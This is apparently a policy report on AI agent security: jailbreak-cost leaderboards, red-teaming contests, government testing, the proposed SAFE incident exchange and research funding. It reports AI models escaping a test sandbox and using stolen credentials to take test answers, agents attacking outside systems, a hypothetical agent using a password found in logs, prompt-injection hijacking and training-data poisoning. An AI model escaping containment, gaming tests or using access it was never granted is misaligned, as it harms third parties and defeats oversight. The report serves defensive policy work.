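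Part of the dispute is about what to measure. A defence that an expert can beat after a week of work may still stop nearly everyone else, and a success rate doesn't show this well. FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave runs, tries to measure the difficulty of an attack in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks four leading models by what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. A price seems easier to act on than a percentage, but it would fall suddenly if somebody published a working method, so it needs regular updates, as a benchmark does.

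One of Gray Swan's contest organisers makes a similar case for contests in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, saying that benchmarks without adaptive attacks give a "false sense of security" and presenting the Arena as the remedy. The company sells testing, so this is partly an advertisement, but CAISI's experience with AgentDojo supports the argument. Contests are adaptive because people see how the agent responds and try again. After a contest, the winning attacks become another fixed set that goes out of date, and holding regular rounds is the only part of the arrangement that addresses this.

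### Government institutes

CAISI and UK AISI write attacks, help to design and judge contests, and receive the data. According to its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI joined the Arena to see what dedicated attackers can do to models that already resist known attacks, and it expects to use the participants' strategies in its own tests.

The institutes' access depends on the model. They can download and test an open-weight model without its developer's consent. CAISI did this with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and reported that they were easier to hijack than leading US models. In some cases an attacker could get them to send phishing emails or hand over a user's login details. The Arena's results also suggested this, though CAISI is a US agency and was comparing foreign products with domestic ones.

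For closed models, the institutes need the developer's cooperation, especially to test a model before release or with its filters off. This cooperation gives the government better information than any outsider has, but it lets the developer decide how much of it others see. For example, the public learned of CAISI's verdict on Claude Fable 5's safeguards through Anthropic, without figures. An institute that depends on a developer's goodwill for early access to the next model also has a reason to soften its criticism. It would help if developers and institutes agreed before a test on what the institute may publish.

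In CAISI's work on AgentDojo, five attacks had an average success rate of 57%, but some succeeded far more often than others. Their tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger, through running a malicious program, to copying a user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average gives the harmless email and the ransom equal weight. CAISI recommends reporting each task separately, and points out that a rare success can still matter most if the damage is large.

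### The international joint exercises

Institutes in different countries could easily test the same model and reach different conclusions, because they make different choices about attempts, filters and scoring. To reduce these differences, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has run joint exercises. UK AISI dates the first two to November 2024 and February 2025. One of them tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Joint work suits this subject because no single institute is likely to have good testers in all the languages concerned.

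The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents. Its report covers leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2025). The United Kingdom, Singapore and Japan led the work, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea took part (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). The European Commission's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025).

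In these exercises the institutes supply the tasks, share the results and publish a report. The stated aim is to improve methods, so the reports are a poor basis for ranking models. The exercises also do little to pool new attacks, which is the main benefit of a contest. The United States is not listed as a participant in the agent exercise, although CAISI had worked with UK AISI on the same kind of test a few months earlier. If the two institutes with the most data on attacks score agents differently from the rest, joint reports by the others will be less conclusive than they could be.

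The most useful agreement for the network may be a short list of facts that every result must include. The same Arena data give a success rate of 3.2% or 12.8%, depending on whether the denominator is attempts or submissions. A model can score 4.7% or 63% on one benchmark, depending on the number of attempts. Each of these numbers is correct, but a government that compared one institute's low figure with another's high one could easily restrict the wrong model. Institutes can report the denominator, the number of attempts, whether the filters were on and whether the attacks adapted without revealing any attacks or first agreeing on one method.

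## Confidential sharing of incidents and near misses

Companies need to learn from what agents do to real systems as well as from how they behave in simulated tests. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sandbox during an internal test of their hacking ability. According to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), the models used stolen credentials and previously unknown software vulnerabilities to take test answers from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ten days later Anthropic described attacks by three of its models during tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet.

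The makers of the vulnerable software can patch it and publish advisories, but other companies can't learn from an advisory why the models left the test or what might have stopped them.

### What a vulnerability report leaves out

An agent might find a valid password in a file and use it to enter a system that its operator never meant it to reach. Every program involved may have worked as designed, in which case there is no faulty version to replace and no product weakness for a CVE identifier to describe. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that when a model uses access it shouldn't have reached, "there's no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier ..."

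The attack on Hugging Face involved vulnerabilities that somebody could patch, and operators can also change a password or cut an agent's permissions. But these repairs protect only one company, and another company's agent may do the same thing with a different password.

Krell expects the most useful reports to concern near misses, events in which harm or a policy violation almost occurred. A breach tends to become public because it has a victim. If an agent probes a boundary and fails to cross it, usually only its operator can know about the attempt, and the operator has little reason to tell anyone.

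*Mind the Gap* (2024), a position paper on AI security reporting, had already argued that simply applying existing cybersecurity methods to AI was "doomed to fail". The difficulties it lists include protecting intellectual property in models and data, and getting the right party to take responsibility. In the password example, the model's developer, the agent's operator and whoever left the password in the file could each blame the other two.

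### The Open Secure AI Alliance

NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI's disclosure. SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) lists Cisco, Cloudflare, IBM, Red Hat, Hugging Face and OpenClaw among the founding partners. By 4 August the alliance had more than 120 members, including Amazon, Microsoft, BlackRock and Visa, but not Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Amazon and Microsoft also exchange information privately with those three companies through the Frontier Model Forum, but its rules limit what they may do with the information they receive.

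Members mostly contribute open-source software, including testing tools such as garak and PyRIT. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* lists the contributions, two of which are directly useful for learning from incidents. Uber has released key parts of a system that reconstructs what an agent did, from the prompt through the tool calls to the outcome. The system handles more than 200,000 agent sessions a day. Microsoft's RAMPART turns real incidents into tests that developers can run whenever they change their software.

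The alliance argues that defenders need open models, which they can inspect, adapt and run on their own machines. Its main example is Hugging Face, whose staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial closed models. The models' safeguards blocked the work, so the staff switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, gives this as the reason for founding the alliance, in a statement quoted in *Open Secure AI Alliance Proposes SAFE Framework for AI Security Incidents* (Mboizi, 2026). The example is a good argument for giving defenders a model whose safeguards don't block the analysis of attacks, but a weaker one for open weights in particular, because the developer of a closed model could give verified defenders a less restricted version, as Anthropic does for selected partners with Mythos 5.

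The argument also suits the members' businesses. A company that runs an open model itself has to buy or rent hardware, and NVIDIA sells the chips. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* says that capable open models extend rivalry to "chips, applications, and services", which many members sell. Some contributions also promote products. CrowdStrike's contribution includes an NVIDIA model that the company is adapting to write queries for its commercial software, and Cisco's governance tool runs on top of NVIDIA's agent software. Red Hat used the same article to present the alliance's incident proposal and to explain why it had signed a Microsoft letter supporting open-weight models.

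The incident proposal is supposed to apply equally to open and closed models. But the alliance's members use models from the three absent companies, so incidents involving those models could reach the exchange without the developer there to explain or correct the account. Incidents with open models may be harder to notice, because the developer can't see what a downloaded model does. The number of reports to this exchange is therefore not a reliable way to compare the safety of open and closed models.

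### What SAFE would require

The proposal is called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation, which hosts the alliance, published the draft on 4 August and asked for comments. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) credits contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat.

Under the proposal described in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to report when an AI system accesses or exploits someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that this is unauthorised. They would also have to report certain near misses. Because the draft states that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", a company would have to report an attack even if the agent mistook the target for a simulation.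 This rule is clearly a response to the summer's incidents.

After such an event, the member preserves the evidence. TinyFish's *What the Evidence List Actually Defines* (2026), from a newsletter on AI agents, counts nine categories of evidence, including prompts, execution traces, tool calls, the agent's identity and permissions, and any human approvals. Justin Boitano of NVIDIA compares the harness to an aircraft's flight recorder because it can monitor everything the agent does.

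Axios and Cybersecurity Dive agree on the main deadlines:

| Deadline | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notifies the affected organisation |
| 72 hours | Notifies customers whose data the incident has credibly exposed |
| 4 business days | Sends SAFE an initial confidential report |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report, when appropriate |
| 90 days | Provides an update on the repairs |

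SAFE would be less confidential than its description suggests, because members are also supposed to publish something within a month. But that duty is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", and a cautious lawyer could find such a constraint in almost any case.

SAFE would analyse the reports for failures that recur across companies. It could publish recommendations, reusable tests, rules for detecting attacks and model configurations. The Linux Foundation wants SAFE to be governed independently, so that no single vendor or part of the industry controls the findings. Government agencies could attend as "non-controlling observers". The draft does not specify who would employ the analysts or hold the evidence. TinyFish objects that reports would go to the alliance itself.

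### A near miss at a freight company

Suppose a freight company uses an agent to check delivery records, and the agent finds that one is missing. It searches some old logs, finds a password for a warehouse operator's stock system and tries to log in. The login fails because the system also requires a code from an employee's phone. The agent gives up and marks the record as missing.

On Wednesday morning an engineer at the freight company notices the attempt. She saves the agent's instructions, the log it read, the failed login and the permissions that let it contact an outside system. The freight company then warns the warehouse, which changes the password. The 72-hour rule doesn't apply because no customer data has leaked.

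If the event counts as a near miss that members must report, and the deadline runs from discovery, SAFE should receive the confidential report by the following Tuesday. The deadline's starting point matters because a company may discover an event long after it happened. The report shouldn't contain the password, because the exchange would otherwise accumulate other people's credentials.

SAFE's reviewers would then go through the whole application. They would ask why the model treated finding a password as permission to use it, why the log contained one, why the harness allowed the connection, and why nobody noticed until morning. They can't tell from a single report which of these problems is common. If five other members report agents using passwords from logs, SAFE could recommend that harnesses remove passwords before the model reads a log. It could also publish a test that every member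 could run, with a fake password planted in a file.

By day 30 the freight company might publish a short account, though it could reasonably decide not to for a failed login. By day 90 it would report that it had blocked the agent's outside connections.

The process depends on the engineer's log. TinyFish points out that a list of required evidence determines which events an institution can see. If the company had kept only the agent's final answer, it would have known only about a missing delivery record, and the warehouse would have known only about one failed login.

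The company's lawyers could also stop the report. TinyFish's *Flight Recorders Without Immunity* quotes the draft's statement that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", and warns that people suing a company could demand the evidence it has preserved. The warehouse probably wouldn't sue, since it has lost nothing, but the lawyers might still prefer that the company phone the warehouse instead of writing a report that describes an attempt to enter someone else's system.

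### The draft since August

SAFE still seems to be a draft. In early September the alliance's website still listed it as the current request for comments, and there has been no public sign since then that members have adopted it or that anyone has filed a report. The alliance is still growing. GitLab joined on 19 October, but its announcement, *Building AI security in the open* (2026), describes the company's own security work and doesn't mention SAFE.

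The three absent developers plan to set up an independent body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to ETV Bharat (2026), an Indian news outlet relaying a report by The Information. The body would write practical standards for the companies' public safety commitments and could start work in late 2026 or early 2027. The companies could still join SAFE, since the new body would set standards rather than collect incidents. But they would probably prefer to give sensitive reports to a body they had helped to design.

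Governments have also started to discuss exchanges. In late October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary pilot for sharing reports of AI failures and near misses across borders. According to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026), the pilot would begin with common incident categories and secure reporting. Finland and Norway said experts would hold talks, but nobody has set a timetable.

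### Why pilots report their mistakes

SAFE is modeled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes using ASRS. He had briefly flown into restricted airspace in California because another radio call drowned out part of the controller's message. The controller had told him to stay out, but he thought he had clearance. Nothing happened, but the same misunderstanding could have caused a collision on another day.

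When a pilot like Accascina files an ASRS report, it goes to NASA, which has no power to punish him, rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which does. NASA removes his name before anyone else sees the report and sends him proof that he filed it. The FAA waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation reported within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident or the pilot is a repeat offender. TinyFish says that people have filed over a million reports and that the system has never exposed a reporter's identity. This is good evidence that pilots trust ASRS, but it doesn't show how many accidents the system has prevented.

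SAFE has no comparable protection. It lists removing identifying details as a principle but has yet to put this into practice. No regulator has promised to waive penalties, and no law keeps the reports out of court. SAFE also demands more than ASRS, which lets pilots choose whether to file. SAFE members agree to deadlines and, in principle, to publication. Julien Soriano of NVIDIA told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". The alliance is relying on the security industry's habit of sharing information about threats, but that information is mostly about attackers' methods. A company is presumably more willing to tell rivals about those than about its own agent's attempt to break into a warehouse's computer.

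Copying the aviation rules would leave at least two problems. A pilot can file a report without asking an employer, but SAFE's members are mainly organisations, where managers and lawyers will decide what to send. There are also many pilots but only a few developers of leading models, so readers could often guess whose model was involved even after SAFE removed the name.

The FAA's exception for deliberate violations would exclude very few AI incidents, because hardly any company intends its agent to attack a stranger. The exception for repeat offenders would matter more, since a company whose agents kept making the same mistake would lose its protection.

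Reader Justin Philip Flores raised a harder objection in the comments on Accascina's article. Air traffic controllers can see an aircraft enter restricted airspace even if the pilot does not report it, but nobody outside an AI company can watch its agents this way. Flores says that Anthropic did not examine its own logs until OpenAI had disclosed its incident. He also doubts that legislators would offer AI companies immunity after a summer of such disclosures. Accascina replied that SAFE would at least provide a common system of record, which does not yet exist.

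Flores's point about radar also helps explain why pilots value the FAA's waiver of penalties. The FAA may find out about a violation even if the pilot doesn't report it. But a company that expects nobody to discover its near miss gains nothing from a promise of leniency.

### Public databases and the planned US centre

Unlike SAFE, public databases show everyone what they collect. The AI Incident Database keeps a collective record of past failures because companies repeat them without one, and its founder also cites aviation as the model. Anyone can search it, including small companies that would never join an industry alliance. Some reporting tools, such as FLARE-AI, can now also send reports to databases.

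But these databases rely heavily on the news, so they will rarely contain a near miss like the freight company's. Their incident records usually lack the prompts and logs that would explain what happened. They are better for showing what kinds of harm have occurred than for working out which control failed.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about AI security threats among operators of critical infrastructure. Banking and other industries already have such centres, where members warn one another about attacks. The AI centre would be a natural place to report that someone was planting instructions in calendar invitations. The freight company's near miss fits less well because there was no attacker. Gold Eagle, which according to Mondaq is run jointly by the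 Treasury, CISA and the Department of War, wouldn't take a report of the near miss either, since it handles only software vulnerabilities.

### Compulsory reporting in the EU and California

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. It defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A near miss has none of these results, so the reporting requirement doesn't cover it.

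The attack on Hugging Face tested the mandatory reporting systems of the EU and California. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says that OpenAI notified the EU authorities but that EU rules don't require an independent investigation. California officials said that the incident fell below the state's reporting threshold. That threshold is probably too high if it excludes a model's attack on another company. GovAI adds that the public learned of the recent incidents only from independent researchers, government testers, the AI companies and the companies their agents had breached.

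The systems differ in what they can learn and in what they offer the person or company that reports:

| | ASRS | SAFE draft | AI Incident Database | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Pilots and other aviation staff | Member organisations | Anyone, often from news reports | Developers of the most capable models |
| Who receives the report | NASA | SAFE | The public | The AI Office |
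| Is reporting compulsory? | No | Yes, for those who choose to join | No | Yes |
| Near misses | Yes | Some | Rarely | No |
| Protection for the reporter | Anonymity and a limited waiver of penalties | None in law | None needed for public news | No waiver for reporting |
| What the public sees | Reports without names, and safety bulletins | Recommendations and some preliminary reports | The entries | No routine publication |

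### What would make a company report

The case for voluntary, confidential reporting is strongest for near misses. Legislators can't list in advance every odd thing an agent might do, and a legal duty broad enough to cover them all would flood the regulator with trivial reports. A company that fears punishment will also report as little as the law allows, but reviewers need the embarrassing details. An industry exchange can also start sooner than a law, which takes years. The alliance published its draft eight days after it was founded.

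The case for compulsory reporting is strongest when withholding information would harm others. Victims need to know that an agent entered their systems, and customers need to know whether the supplier has fixed the problem. A voluntary exchange receives the least information from companies with the most to hide, and none from companies that don't join. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models caused the incidents that prompted SAFE, have not joined. Public reporting also lets outside researchers check an investigation's conclusions.

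A simple calculation helps to separate the two cases. Let C be what a report is likely to cost the company in legal fees, lawsuits and lost business. Let D be the extra damage if outsiders discover an event that the company kept quiet about, and p the probability that they do. A company that considers only its own costs will report when

C < pD.

Suppose D is $10 million. If the agent has broken into another company, the victim may well notice, so p might be 60%, which makes pD $6 million. Reporting is then probably cheaper than silence, and a legal penalty for silence would widen the gap by raising D. For a near miss, p might be 1%, which makes pD only $100,000. Legal review of the report could easily cost that much. A higher penalty would help only a little, because the company doesn't expect anyone to find out. Lowering C, as ASRS does for pilots, is more effective.

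The numbers are invented, and the formula omits what a company learns from other members' reports. But the company would learn this whether or not it reported its own near misses, so the benefit gives it little reason to report them.

This suggests using both methods, as aviation does. Operators must report accidents to a government investigator, and pilots can tell NASA about their mistakes in confidence. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also recommends combining compulsory and voluntary reporting for AI, with reports going to an independent outside body. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examined nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and considers thresholds above which reporting is compulsory, alongside voluntary channels. The two methods can support each other. If regulators could inspect companies' logs, p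 would rise, and companies would have more reason to want the protection of a confidential channel.

For the confidential part, legislators could keep the report and SAFE's analysis out of court but still allow the underlying logs as evidence. A victim could then prove what the agent had done, but nobody could use the company's candid account of its mistakes against it. This seems easier to defend than general immunity, though it would leave companies with some of the risk that TinyFish describes.

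Accascina proposes keeping individual reports secret but making their lessons public by default, with narrow, documented and time-limited exceptions. The company concerned could correct errors and point out dangers, but it wouldn't decide alone whether publication was safe. He also wants public institutions and more countries involved before the pilot phase fixes the categories. As a warning, he cites the internet's naming system, which the US government began moving to private-sector coordination in 1998 and which, in his view, took until 2016 to gain international legitimacy. SAFE could incorporate both suggestions while it is still a draft, and neither would require giving governments access to the confidential reports.

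## Proposals for a dedicated AI security research community

An incident exchange may reveal that agents at several companies keep using passwords they find in logs, but somebody still has to find out why the models do it and whether a remedy that works on one model also works on others a year later. Vendors research their own products and bounties pay for single findings, but neither arrangement suits these questions. Several organisations therefore want to build an AI security research community with its own agenda, funding and meeting places.

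### What vendors and bounties leave undone

Suppose a university team wants to test whether the filters that vendors add after a prompt-injection report still stop similar attacks a year later. A bounty pays for the first reproducible bypass, so the team would earn nothing for finding that every filter holds, though any buyer would like to see that result. A vendor could run the study on its own product, but it would learn little about its competitors' filters and might not want to publish a bad result.

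A team testing filters against attacks needs a year's pay from a funder with no preference about the result. It also needs expertise in both machine learning and security, a collection of past attacks, and permission to try them. Vendors and contest organisers keep most of these attacks private. Reviewers have to check that the team adapted its attacks to each filter, and other teams should be able to reuse the data. Publishing a paper whose main finding is that a defence worked must not harm the team members' careers.

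The Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026) describes similar needs, based on a consultation of researchers and funders in ten countries. It covers how attackers might use AI rather than attacks on AI applications, but many of the obstacles are the same. Researchers can't reproduce one another's evaluations, and those outside a small circle of official evaluators depend on access that developers can withdraw. They can't afford enough computing, and people skilled in both AI and security tend to leave for companies that pay better. Safety researchers and security researchers also start from different ideas of the risk. The paper is better treated as testimony than as a survey, because it quotes its respondents anonymously and ends by inviting readers to join the Forum's own coalition.

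### Who chooses the problems

One of those respondents, an independent researcher in Switzerland, said that "we already broadly know what we need to study" and that shared infrastructure is missing. Most of the proposals begin with another list of topics, which adds little if the researcher is right.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit known for its lists of the worst risks to web software. Volunteers in its GenAI Security Project write similar lists for LLM applications. In December 2024, OWASP added an Agentic Security Initiative to the project (OWASP, 2024). A year later, it published a Top 10 list of risks for agents, with input from more than 100 security researchers (OWASP, 2025).

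The initiative launched an Agentic Research Council on 4 June 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*, the Council is meant to keep a public list of research topics, hold regular working groups, sponsor doctoral research and feed the results into guidance and tools. John Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the initiative, says that researchers and practitioners already inform one another "in an ad hoc fashion" and that he wants to coordinate this. In the filter example, the Council could list the question and perhaps fund a doctoral student to answer it, although the announcement gave no budget.

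There is little sign yet of what the Council has done. Its first listed topic of interest is a preprint on the risks that arise when several agents interact, which the initiative published in April, before the launch. OWASP (2026) didn't mention the Council when it announced the project's new work in September. The announcement did include a new edition of the Top 10 for LLM applications, for which volunteers compared experts' rankings with thousands of recorded incidents. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says the rankings and incidents matched most clearly on excessive agency, where an agent has more power than its task requires. This comparison is a better way to choose problems than a vote alone, though incident records miss leaks that nobody notices.

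The US National Academies are working on a research agenda of a more conventional kind. NSF's *EAGER*, the record of a National Science Foundation grant, puts the cost of a workshop and an issue paper at $250,000. The workshop took place on 20 and 21 April 2026. National Academies' *Securing AI Systems* (2026), the programme, lists sessions on how AI security differs from older fields, what attackers can do, how to secure agents and how to measure progress. As D’Amico (2026), in *Securing AI Systems*, explains, the discussion will inform the issue paper, which is supposed to set out gaps and priorities. National Academies' *Toward a Research Agenda for Securing Artificial Intelligence* still described that paper as in progress on 20 August, eleven days before the grant period ended. (The Academies did publish a paper in June, but it concerns what AI does to cybersecurity in general, according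 to Galvin (2026), in *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*.)

The government funded the workshop, but company employees had a large part in the discussion. The panellists and moderators in the session on agents came from NIST, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Qualcomm, an identity consultancy and an industry association, and none came from a university. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had no speakers on the programme, which seems a loss for a meeting about securing systems that often run on their models.

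*Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security*, published in May 2026 on OECD.AI, the OECD's website for AI policy, gives a shorter list of priorities. It calls on researchers to find out why some prompt injections work on many models, make agents and the tools they connect to more secure, and learn to detect poisoned models, which attackers have altered by planting material in the training data.

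The article's example of poisoning shows what joint research can add. In 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 malicious documents could be enough to poison models of very different sizes. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a sizeable share of the training data, so that larger models would be harder to poison. In a training set of a billion documents, 0.1% would be a million documents, whereas one person could put 250 online. A bug bounty would be unlikely to produce this result, because the researchers had to train models of several sizes to get it.

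To support such work, the article proposes four "building blocks". Countries would share benchmarks and testing environments, improve the channels for reporting AI vulnerabilities, agree on reference points for secure design, and hold regular exchanges between governments and companies. The plan relies on existing bodies such as the G7 and government AI institutes, and it offers no funding. A disclaimer states that the opinions are the authors' own and don't necessarily reflect the official views of the OECD or its members.

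The ranking method also affects which problems make a list. *Expert Survey* (2025) ranked research areas by multiplying importance by tractability, for a maximum of 25. If both scales run from 1 to 5, as the maximum suggests, a problem with 5 for importance and 2 for tractability scores 10, while one with 4 for each scores 16. Forecasting model capabilities ranked first, and six of the top ten areas concerned better evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Eight other areas, some of them in applied security, were rated highly important but not tractable with $10 million over two years. Companies and short grants will tend to avoid these areas because they are less tractable, so they may be the best argument for a research community that lasts longer than a grant.

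Much of this agenda-setting takes place outside peer review. Schmidt Sciences' *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (2025), a workshop report, says that its recommendations have had no formal review and asks readers for informal comments. That is reasonable for a list of priorities but would not be enough for a claim that a defence works.

### Money and access to models

The UK's Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) was announced on 25 November 2024 with £8.2 million from the government's Integrated Security Fund (LASR, 2024). The partners are the Alan Turing Institute, Oxford, Queen's University Belfast and Plexal, a company that brings in start-ups and larger firms. According to LASR's *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth*, universities supply the basic research, companies report the problems they meet in practice, and the government works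 with commercial partners to turn findings into tools. The stated purpose includes "commercial advantage" as well as national security, and a study that finds a British product insecure would serve national security better than commercial advantage.

LASR posted calls for applications on agent security and on AI infrastructure in January 2026, each open for about six weeks, and it publishes research findings on its website. Its administration seems less developed. In late May, its home page still had "Lorem ipsum" filler text where it should have described openings for doctoral students. Students looking for AI security training would have been among the page's readers, though the page is not a measure of LASR's research.

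The largest new US scheme is AI Forge, which DARPA's *AI Forge* describes as a joint project of that defence research agency and the National Science Foundation, in collaboration with CAISI. It pays for university research in three areas, one of which is adversarial robustness, or resistance to deliberate attack. The other two are interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and control. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* sets out the procedure:

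1. The non-profit Riverside Research publishes a set of challenges to universities that have joined, roughly every six months.
2. Each university may submit one abstract of up to five pages, addressing one challenge.
3. A Governing Council invites some of the teams to a pitch day and selects the winners.
4. Riverside Research negotiates contracts, and the teams have 12 months to do the work and demonstrate the results to the Council.

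In the first cycle, a project could cost up to $1.5 million, including labour and overheads. Teams request cloud computing and model credits separately. This support would pay for much of the filter study if one of the challenges covered it. But the credits may provide only the access that any paying customer has, which is enough for testing filters from outside but not for finding out why an attack worked. Only US citizens and permanent residents can lead a project. By late August, 129 institutions had joined, but no project was active yet.

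Access to companies' models matters because universities now build hardly any leading ones. According to a count cited by the Paris Peace Forum, 87 of the notable models released in 2025 came from industry and one came from a university. In July 2026, the European Commission announced a plan for access to advanced models, including what to do if a developer withdraws access, but it had not decided whether independent researchers would benefit.

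Most of the other money comes from foundations, and very little of it is specifically for AI security. The figures below for the last four programmes come from the Paris Peace Forum.

| Programme | Amount | Who pays | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forge | Up to $1.5 million a project for 12 months | US government sponsors | Interpretability, control and resistance to attack |
| LASR | £8.2 million at launch in 2024 | UK government | AI security |
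| Hewlett Foundation's new initiative | $100 million over five years from 2026 | A foundation | Technology and security, especially of critical infrastructure |
| Coefficient Giving's 2025 call | About $40 million | A foundation | Technical AI safety |
| AI2050 | $125 million over five years | Schmidt Sciences | AI that benefits society |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million in initial commitments, 2023 | Four AI developers and several philanthropists | AI safety, partly overlapping with security |

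The Paris Peace Forum estimates that for every $400 invested in making AI more capable, philanthropists spend about one dollar on safety and security research, and almost none of that goes to work that overlaps with cybersecurity. The comparison omits public money, which is now considerable. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports £360 million in backing for the UK AI Security Institute and about $10 million this year for its US counterpart. In October the British government promised its institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That increase is about fifteen times what LASR received at launch. But an institute that mainly tests models for its government can't replace universities that choose their own research questions.

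Grants are also slow. A US philanthropist told the Paris Peace Forum that getting from the call for proposals to payment takes five months at best, so a 12-month project would produce results after at least 17 months. Government institutes estimated in early 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete unaided was doubling every 4.7 months. If this continued, it would grow about twelvefold in 17 months (17/4.7 ≈ 3.6 doublings). The estimate measures models' skill at attacking, not their resistance to attack, but vendors also replace models and filters quickly. The delay is acceptable for the filter study, because it is meant to take a year, but not for a comparison of this month's agents.

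It is also unclear whether a long review picks the right projects. The white paper cites a finding that two reviewers who evaluate the same proposal in detail agree barely more often than by chance, and it mentions a European foundation that draws lots among proposals above a quality threshold. A lottery would save time, but it wouldn't help a proposal that reviewers had already marked down because half of it was outside their field. Joint panels from both fields, which the paper also mentions, look more useful for AI security.

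### Training, pay and places to meet

The Association for Computational Linguistics, the main society for researchers in language technology, has had an interest group on security, SIGSEC, since about late 2023. SIGSEC runs a mailing list, regular talks and an annual workshop, and membership is free. The group aims to connect its members with the information security field, and says security researchers were already pursuing that connection.

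One of SIGSEC's first talks shows why language researchers and security specialists need each other. It was about embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning in many search systems. According to its title, embeddings reveal almost as much as the text itself. A language researcher may think of them as a convenient way to compare documents, while someone protecting those documents needs to know whether a thief who copied only the numbers could reconstruct the text. SIGSEC gives the two groups an inexpensive way to meet, but its announcement mentions no grants to pay for the work that follows. Its founding president worked for both a Danish university and NVIDIA.

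The AI Security Forum, a separate series of conferences, held a one-day event in Washington on 9 July 2025, with sessions on protecting hardware and model weights (AI Security Forum, 2025). A second followed in Las Vegas on 7 August, when many security researchers are in the city for Black Hat and DEF CON. AI Security Forum's *Vegas Forum Schedule* (2025) includes practical workshops on building tests of agents. The organisers marked the talk on how Anthropic reached its ASL-3 security standard as not to be recorded or shared, so people who weren't in the room couldn't learn from it or check it.

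Paying researchers is harder than finding them a place to talk. University of Oxford (2026) advertised a two-year research post on the security of agents, funded by Schmidt Sciences, at £39,424 to £47,779 a year. Anthropic's top bounty of $35,000 for one universal jailbreak is about eight months' pay at the lower salary, which is about $52,600 a year at the exchange rate The Indian Express uses. A bounty hunter may earn nothing, but somebody with a talent for breaking models has little financial reason to spend two years on what the advertisement calls "foundational security theory". *DPhil Scholarship, Security of AI Systems, FLock.io Oxford* offers a funded doctoral place from October 2026 under a company's name. Each of these is a single position, so they can't train many people for the field.

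The five proposals and bodies that aim most directly at a research community differ a good deal in what they have behind them:

| | Origin | Money | Output so far | Ties to companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Research Council | OWASP volunteers, June 2026 | No budget announced | A preprint by the parent initiative | Security vendors sponsor the parent project |
| National Academies workshop | National Science Foundation's request, April 2026 | $250,000 | The workshop, with a paper to follow | Many speakers from companies |
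| OECD.AI article | Unofficial article, May 2026 | None | The article | None stated |
| LASR | UK government, November 2024 | £8.2 million at launch | Research findings and calls for applications | Companies take part |
| SIGSEC | Language researchers, about 2023 | None stated, free membership | Talks and an annual workshop | First president partly employed by NVIDIA |

### A new field or a branch of computer security

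Joshua Saxe, a keynote speaker in Las Vegas, argued that securing agents is "not fundamentally different" from earlier problems such as malware and ransomware. He says the industry spent years looking for a universal solution to those problems without finding one, but reduced the risk to an acceptable level by combining many partial measures. He expects the same for agents. On this view, AI security needs more people and money but already belongs to the existing security field.

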